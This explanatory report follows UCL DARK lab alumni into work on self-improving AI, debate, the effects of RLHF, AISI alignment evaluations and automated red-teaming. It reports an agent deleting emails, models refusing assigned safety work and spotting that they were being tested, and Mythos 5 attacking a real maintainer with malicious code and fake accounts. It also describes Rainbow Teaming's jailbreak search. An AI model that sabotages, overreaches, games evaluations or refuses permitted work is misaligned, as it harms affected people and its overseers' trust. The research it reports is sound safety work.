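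Their examples are less convincing. In one, an agent running on the OpenClaw software deleted a user's emails because it had lost an earlier instruction to ask first. That was a memory failure in an assistant doing an ordinary task and had little to do with a search for novelty. They also describe speed, novelty and safety as a trilemma, in which improving any two must make the third worse. They don't prove this, and better monitoring could presumably make a system safer without making it slower or less creative.

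### Recursive

Clune, who co-wrote the 2020 warning and also worked on Genie, later co-founded Recursive Superintelligence with Rocktäschel, chief executive Richard Socher, Yuandong Tian and others. In May 2026 the company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, in a round co-led by GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes the company's thesis that AI will reach superintelligence by learning to improve itself through open-ended algorithms. In July, Amazon announced a $410 million deal to provide the company with computing power over several years.

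This goes further than the 2024 paper, which treated humans as the most important observers. If AI is to run the research itself, part of the system has to judge which results are worth building on. Hughes and colleagues had allowed for such a component, which they called a "proxy observer". An outside expert interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) doubted that today's models are good enough to do this. The expert argued that the process may stop after the first loop if an AI can't tell whether its own work is any good.

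In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune expects benefits such as cures for diseases to outweigh the dangers. He also thinks humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. He argues that open-ended methods can make AI safer, as Samvelyan's Rainbow Teaming does by searching for prompts that make models misbehave. He writes that Recursive will prioritise safety and "scale those efforts as needed", but he doesn't name any result that would make the company stop, or any outside body that would check its work.

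The argument from inevitability leaves out timing. Even if somebody will eventually build superhuman AI, another well-funded company may bring the date forward and leave less time for safety research. Careful people among the builders help only if they are willing to go slower than their competitors when it matters.

Recursive published its first results in June 2026. The first two rows below come from its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, and the third comes from an AI Engineer conference page (2026).

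| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model on a small computing budget | 0.9372 bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips | 0.699 (higher is better) | 0.754 |

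The competition was serious, since 83 record-setting contributions by humans had produced the NanoGPT record, and dozens of people with hundreds of AI agents had worked on NanoChat. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considers public contests of this kind useful evidence because they let agents be compared with human progress over time. Recursive's method reached the old NanoChat score 1.3 times as fast, but the NanoGPT gain was under 3%.

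Recursive says it chose these tasks partly because they have clear metrics, little random variation, and scoring that it could protect against cheating. DARK had set out to study environments without reliable rewards, so we can't learn much about the lab's original problem from these results. The results also aren't yet recursive self-improvement, because the tasks were to improve small models and chip code, not the system doing the research.

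### Weco AI

Weco AI, a smaller company, has tried to improve the AI agent that does the research. DARK alumnus Zhengyao Jiang (not Minqi Jiang, who worked on level replay) runs the company, which he co-founded with Yuxiang Wu. Its agent, AIDE, writes a program for a machine learning task, runs it, and uses the score to decide what to try next. The attempts form a tree, so AIDE can return to a promising program and branch off in a different direction. According to Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, the newer AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites the agent and keeps the changes that help.

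Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that AIDE² ran for eight days and produced a better agent than one that human experts had tuned for two years. Weco called it the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. As in Promptbreeder, one process does the task and another changes how the first does it, but AIDE² can rewrite much more than a prompt. It is closer to recursive self-improvement than Recursive's June results. For progress to compound, though, each improved agent would also have to be better at producing the next one, and beating a human-tuned agent doesn't establish that.

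### Independent tests

Two recent tests suggest that general-purpose models still have a long way to go. Neither tested Recursive's system, or AIDE².

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to come up with a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covers only one paper, and the comparison is demanding because that paper was a success and most human research projects aren't.

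RSI Bench, from the data company Scale, is broader. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, report on 13 models and 45 tasks from across AI development, with up to 12 hours on a high-end chip for each attempt. A score is the share of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes. For example, going from 11% of problems solved to 74% closes 71% of the gap. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, up from 24.9% for a version released about a month earlier. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or took shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. (They list Tian, Recursive's co-founder, as a senior adviser to the benchmark.)

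The pre-training scores are low partly because of how they are scaled. The scale can treat zero error as the best possible result, which no language model can reach because nobody can predict text perfectly. On that scale, Recursive's NanoChat record would close only 2.8% of the gap (0.0263 out of 0.9372). The comparison is rough, since Recursive started from a record that many people had already worked on, but it means a score of 6% isn't necessarily poor.

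Models look much stronger when compared with human experts. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. On eight research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts and needed less than half as much computing to match them. The same model closed only about a quarter of the gap on RSI Bench. The two findings are compatible because a model can outperform experts and still be far from the theoretical best. However, TasteVal fixed the research problem in advance. Sherburn counts choosing interesting problems as part of research taste but didn't measure it, and an open-ended system would depend most on that ability.

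## Where did the students and collaborators go, and what did they add to AI safety?

Two of the five former doctoral students on DARK's alumni list went into AI safety. Akbir Khan joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Robert Kirk joined the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Alexandra Souly, a former master's student at DARK, also works there.

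| Person | Role in the group | Main work | First post afterwards | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbir Khan | PhD student, 2021–25 | Debate | Anthropic | Anthropic (December 2025) |
| Robert Kirk | PhD student, 2020–25 | Effects of RLHF | AISI | AISI (November 2026) |
| Mikayel Samvelyan | PhD student, 2020–24 | MiniHack, Rainbow Teaming | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind (undated) |
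| Minqi Jiang | PhD student, 2019–23 | Level replay | Google DeepMind | Meta (June 2025) |
| Zhengyao Jiang | PhD student, 2020–24 | Planning methods, AIDE | Weco AI | Weco AI (2026) |
| Laura Ruis | PhD student from 2021 | Language models, debate | None listed | DARK (February 2026) |
| Alexandra Souly | Master's student | Alignment tests at AISI | AISI | AISI (November 2026) |
| Jack Parker-Holder | Regular visitor, later honorary lecturer | ACCEL, Genie | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind (2025) |
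| Roberta Raileanu | Collaborator at Meta, later honorary lecturer | NetHack, effects of RLHF | Meta | Google DeepMind (2026) |

The students' first jobs are taken from the UCL DARK Lab's people page. Minqi Jiang's later move is less certain. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) lists Jiang at Meta, but it also lists Raileanu there a month after she had left for DeepMind. Still, the NanoGPT contest it studied only began in June 2024, after Jiang's doctorate, so Jiang had probably gone back to Meta by then. Recursive later set a record in the same contest. In the 2025 study, AI agents without hints achieved no more than 20% of the speed-ups that humans had found.

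### Debate

RLHF depends on people recognising good answers, so it stops working once a model answers questions that nobody available can check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a solution. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge decides between them. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

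*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a reading exercise. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Each debater had 150 words in each of three rounds. The debaters could quote the story, and a simple program marked which quotes were genuine.

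The main comparison was with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge isn't told when.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

Human judges therefore did almost as well with a debate as people who had read the story. (The 89% comes from an earlier study with slightly harder questions.) Letting the judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. Judges were more often right when they were confident. They were at least 75% sure of their answers to about two thirds of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

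The more surprising result concerned persuasion. One might expect better debaters to be better at fooling people. To find out, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models, and gave each a rating like a chess player's:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. They also rated each debater separately for debates where it had the right answer and debates where it had the wrong one. Debaters did better with the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. When two copies of a strong debater faced each other, the judge was right more often.

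More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. A consultant that always convinced the judge would leave the judge right exactly half the time. In a debate, a persuasive liar at least faces an equally persuasive opponent who can quote the passage that exposes the lie.

The paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to MATS's *Akbir Khan*. Two earlier studies, in 2022, had found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 another team had got good results with human debaters but not with language models.

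Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in Khan's study. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to win debates, which Khan and colleagues had not done, and this also made judges more accurate on reading questions.

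Debate therefore works best when the judge lacks a text that the debaters can quote. That is useful, but a superhuman model would also reason better than its judge, and there may be no passage to quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that their debaters had already been through RLHF, which tends to make models honest. A deceptive model might behave differently. An older worry is that a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that even an honest opponent can't find the mistake. Irving, by then AISI's chief scientist, posted a new version of debate in June 2025 meant to deal with this.

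### What RLHF changes

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, including Grefenstette and Raileanu, studied what RLHF adds to a chatbot's training. Companies usually train a chatbot in two stages after it has learned from a large body of text. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In the second, RLHF, it writes its own answers and a model of human preferences scores them.

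They used a 7-billion-parameter model and two tasks. In the first, they trained the model to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. In the second, they trained it to follow instructions, then tested it on two new sets of instructions. Each instruction in the harder set had several steps. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers against reference answers.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each model's score dropped on unfamiliar inputs, because a model that starts ahead may stay ahead without generalising better. The drops were similar for news articles and the easier instructions, but RLHF's drop was much smaller on the multi-step instructions. RLHF may therefore help most when users ask for something very unlike the training examples, which chatbot users often do.

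But RLHF also made the models' output less varied. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though a third measure, which counted contradictions between them, showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model was tending towards one style.

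An obvious remedy is to keep the model closer to its supervised version. RLHF already includes a penalty for this:

reward = RM(x, y) − β · KL

RM(x, y) is the score for summary y of post x, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the supervised version's. Raising β made the summaries worse and less varied, even though a larger β should keep the model closer to the supervised version and preserve some of its variety. Kirk and colleagues couldn't tell whether the trade-off was unavoidable or a fault of current methods, and suspected it was some of both.

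Almost all the evidence on variety comes from summarization tasks. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

Whether the loss of variety matters depends on which answers one counts. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted variety only among answers that were good enough to use. Models trained on preferences scored higher than supervised ones on this measure because more of their answers were good enough. For example, five different jokes that are all funny are more useful than ten different jokes of which only two are funny. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that the supervised and reward-based stages affect different kinds of variety in different ways, so RLHF isn't solely responsible for the loss. Researchers have since studied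 the question in newer training methods where a program checks the answers, as in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026).

There is now some theory on generalisation too. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on the generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so four times the data halves the limit. The proof assumes a linear reward model and doesn't explain why RLHF would beat supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar kinds of input.

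### Testing alignment at AISI

Kirk finished the doctorate in January 2025 and is now acting lead of AISI's alignment red-teaming group, according to MATS. Red teaming means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. The group studies whether a model would act against its developers' intentions if it had the chance.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models from Anthropic and OpenAI a simulated job as a research assistant at an AI company. The tasks included safety research that a model might have reasons to dislike, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. A model could sabotage the work by quietly doing it badly. An automated grader flagged some cases as sabotage, but every one in the sample the researchers read was a false alarm. Two of the Claude models often refused to help, which is easier to notice than sabotage.

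A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only until the test is over, so Souly and colleagues made their simulation more convincing by copying the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On everyday coding tasks, the best model told the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to spot. When it reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of them, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Opus 4.5. The lack of sabotage is therefore only mildly reassuring.

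In July 2026, during a hacking test run by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model's reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character. Kirk and Souly helped investigate, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack.

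They returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code, this time in a simulation, and edited the summary of its work so far to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked, that an attack would harm someone real and was outside its task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models they tried showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

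Mistaken belief was therefore not the whole explanation. An evaluator who had only put questions to Mythos 5 would have been reassured. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of the training to check. Kirk's 2023 paper had studied much the same question in summarization and instruction following, namely whether what a model learns in fine-tuning carries over to situations unlike the training examples.

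### Rainbow Teaming

AISI's researchers designed their scenarios by hand, while Samvelyan's work automates the search for weaknesses. An automated search tends to find one trick that works and repeat it, missing the model's other weaknesses. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution of each of many kinds. Minqi Jiang, Parker-Holder, Rocktäschel and Raileanu were among the co-authors.

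The search fills a grid of 100 cells. Each row is a type of risk, such as fraud, and each column is a style of attack, such as role play. Every cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style.
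3. The program throws the new prompt away if it is too similar to the old one.
4. The model under test answers the new prompt. Another language model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
5. Whichever prompt led to the less safe answer keeps the cell.

Choosing the cell first matters because a language model might otherwise miss whole categories. The similarity check lowered the share of prompts that worked from 99% to 92%, but without it many of the prompts were near copies of one another.

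After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against two other open models. On average, prompts were about half as successful against a model other than the one they were written for. These figures rely on automated grading. GPT-4 agreed with human graders about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But in a separate test on cybersecurity, an automated grader counted every prompt as a success, while human experts counted 80% to 94%.

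Samvelyan and colleagues then used the prompts to make the small Llama 2 model safer. They trained it on 1,200 of the prompts, each paired with a safe refusal, and kept another 300 for testing.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the 300 unused prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Success of PAIR, a different attack method | 14% | 0% |
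| General knowledge score | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics score | 22.4% | 21.9% |

The 39% is more informative than the 0.3%. The unused prompts behind the 0.3% closely resembled the training prompts, because both came from the same kind of search against the same model. The new search could adapt to the retrained model, and it filled 39% of the grid with working prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and training to help, but they tested only one.

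Meta used Rainbow Teaming to generate extra prompts for safety training, according to its technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It was one of several techniques used for this, so it is hard to know how much safer it made the finished models.

### Links to open-endedness

Rainbow Teaming grew out of the lab's work on open-endedness. Its search procedure is a version of MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm that Jeff Clune, later of Recursive, helped invent. In its immediate predecessor, Samvelyan, Minqi Jiang, Parker-Holder and others searched for situations in simulated football where a trained team had high regret. Samvelyan included Rainbow Teaming in a thesis about agents in open-ended worlds.

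The ideas borrowed from open-endedness also improved the results. Researchers in that field often argue that discoveries serve as stepping stones to very different ones, as the vacuum tube did for the computer. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by running the search without its earlier finds, and it did worse. In a harmless version that looked for trivia questions a model would get wrong, the full method filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch.

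Debate, by contrast, was Irving's idea, and Khan described their research as "shaped by my AI safety concerns". MATS funded two of the three joint lead authors, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic contributed many of the ideas for experiments. Rocktäschel and Grefenstette advised on the work and edited the paper. DARK gave Khan supervisors and a place to do the research, but the method would look much the same if the lab had never studied open-endedness.

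Kirk's paper falls somewhere in between, though closer to Khan's. Rocktäschel appears only in the acknowledgements. Like the lab's other work, the paper deals with generalisation. Minqi Jiang tested agents on levels they hadn't trained on, and Kirk did something similar with Reddit posts and news articles. The paper comes closest to open-endedness in its suggestions for future work, where Kirk and colleagues propose restoring the lost variety with reinforcement learning methods that encourage it.
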